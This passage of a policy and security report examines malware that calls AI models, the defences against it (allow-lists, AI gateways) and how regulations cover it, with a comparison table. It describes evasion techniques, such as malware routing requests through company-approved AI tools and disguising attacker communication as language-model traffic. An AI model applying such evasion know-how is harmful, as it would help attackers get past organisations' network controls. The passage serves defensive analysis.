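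Check Point Research considers it more important that a model's output can determine how malware behaves while it runs. This would weaken any detection rule that looks for actions in a fixed order. CLOSEDQUORUM makes little use of this, since its three working actions can occur in only six orders. Malware that had a model write new code for each step could vary far more, but rules that look for a single harmful action, such as encrypting thousands of files, would still apply.

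### Traffic to legitimate AI services

A stronger objection concerns the table row in which the malware contacts the models, because few companies could block the AI services their employees use.

A company can instead check which program is making the request. It could let only approved applications contact AI services, or send all AI requests through one internal gateway that requires a company login. CLOSEDQUORUM carries its own keys and would fail either check. Both are ordinary restrictions on outgoing traffic applied to a new group of addresses, but a company has to know which of its programs use AI before it can write the rules.

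Two known techniques get around parts of this defence. QUIETVAULT works through AI tools the company has already approved, so its requests would pass. Researchers at Akamai, a web security company, found malware that hides its communication with the attacker behind what looks like a language-model service. A rule that allowed anything resembling AI traffic would let it through. The malware sends what appears to be an encoded string instead of a normally structured request, so a gateway that inspects the content could still detect it.

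Relying on commercial services also has drawbacks for the attacker, including rate limits. Fetterman concludes that such malware replaces some human limitations with those of models and their infrastructure.

The documented malware therefore gives defenders good reason to make existing controls act faster and to keep a list of the programs that are allowed to contact AI services, but little reason to invent new kinds of control. NIST's draft partly calls for faster controls, and comes close to calling for such a list only in its advice on securing AI.

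### Coverage by document

| Document or rule | Names attackers' use of AI? | Asks defenders for anything new? | Binds anyone who could cut off a model's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile | Yes, including AI-generated malware | A little, such as searching incidents for signs of AI | No, it is voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | No | No |
| NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2) | Only as misuse of a generative model | No | No |
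| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft) | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | No | No |
| ATT&CK and ATLAS | Yes | No, but they help with detection | No |
| New York financial regulator's letter | Yes, including new malware variants | No new requirements | No |
| AI Act's duties on systemic risk, with the code of practice | Yes, as cyber offence | No, they apply to model providers | Yes, providers of the most capable models |
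| California's SB 53 | Only catastrophic cyberattacks without human oversight | No, it applies to developers | Partly: large developers must follow their own published plans |
| Providers' terms of use | Yes, they forbid making malware | No | They bind customers; the provider decides when to enforce them |
| Criminal law | No, but it covers malware whatever wrote it | No | Rarely, because it requires intent |
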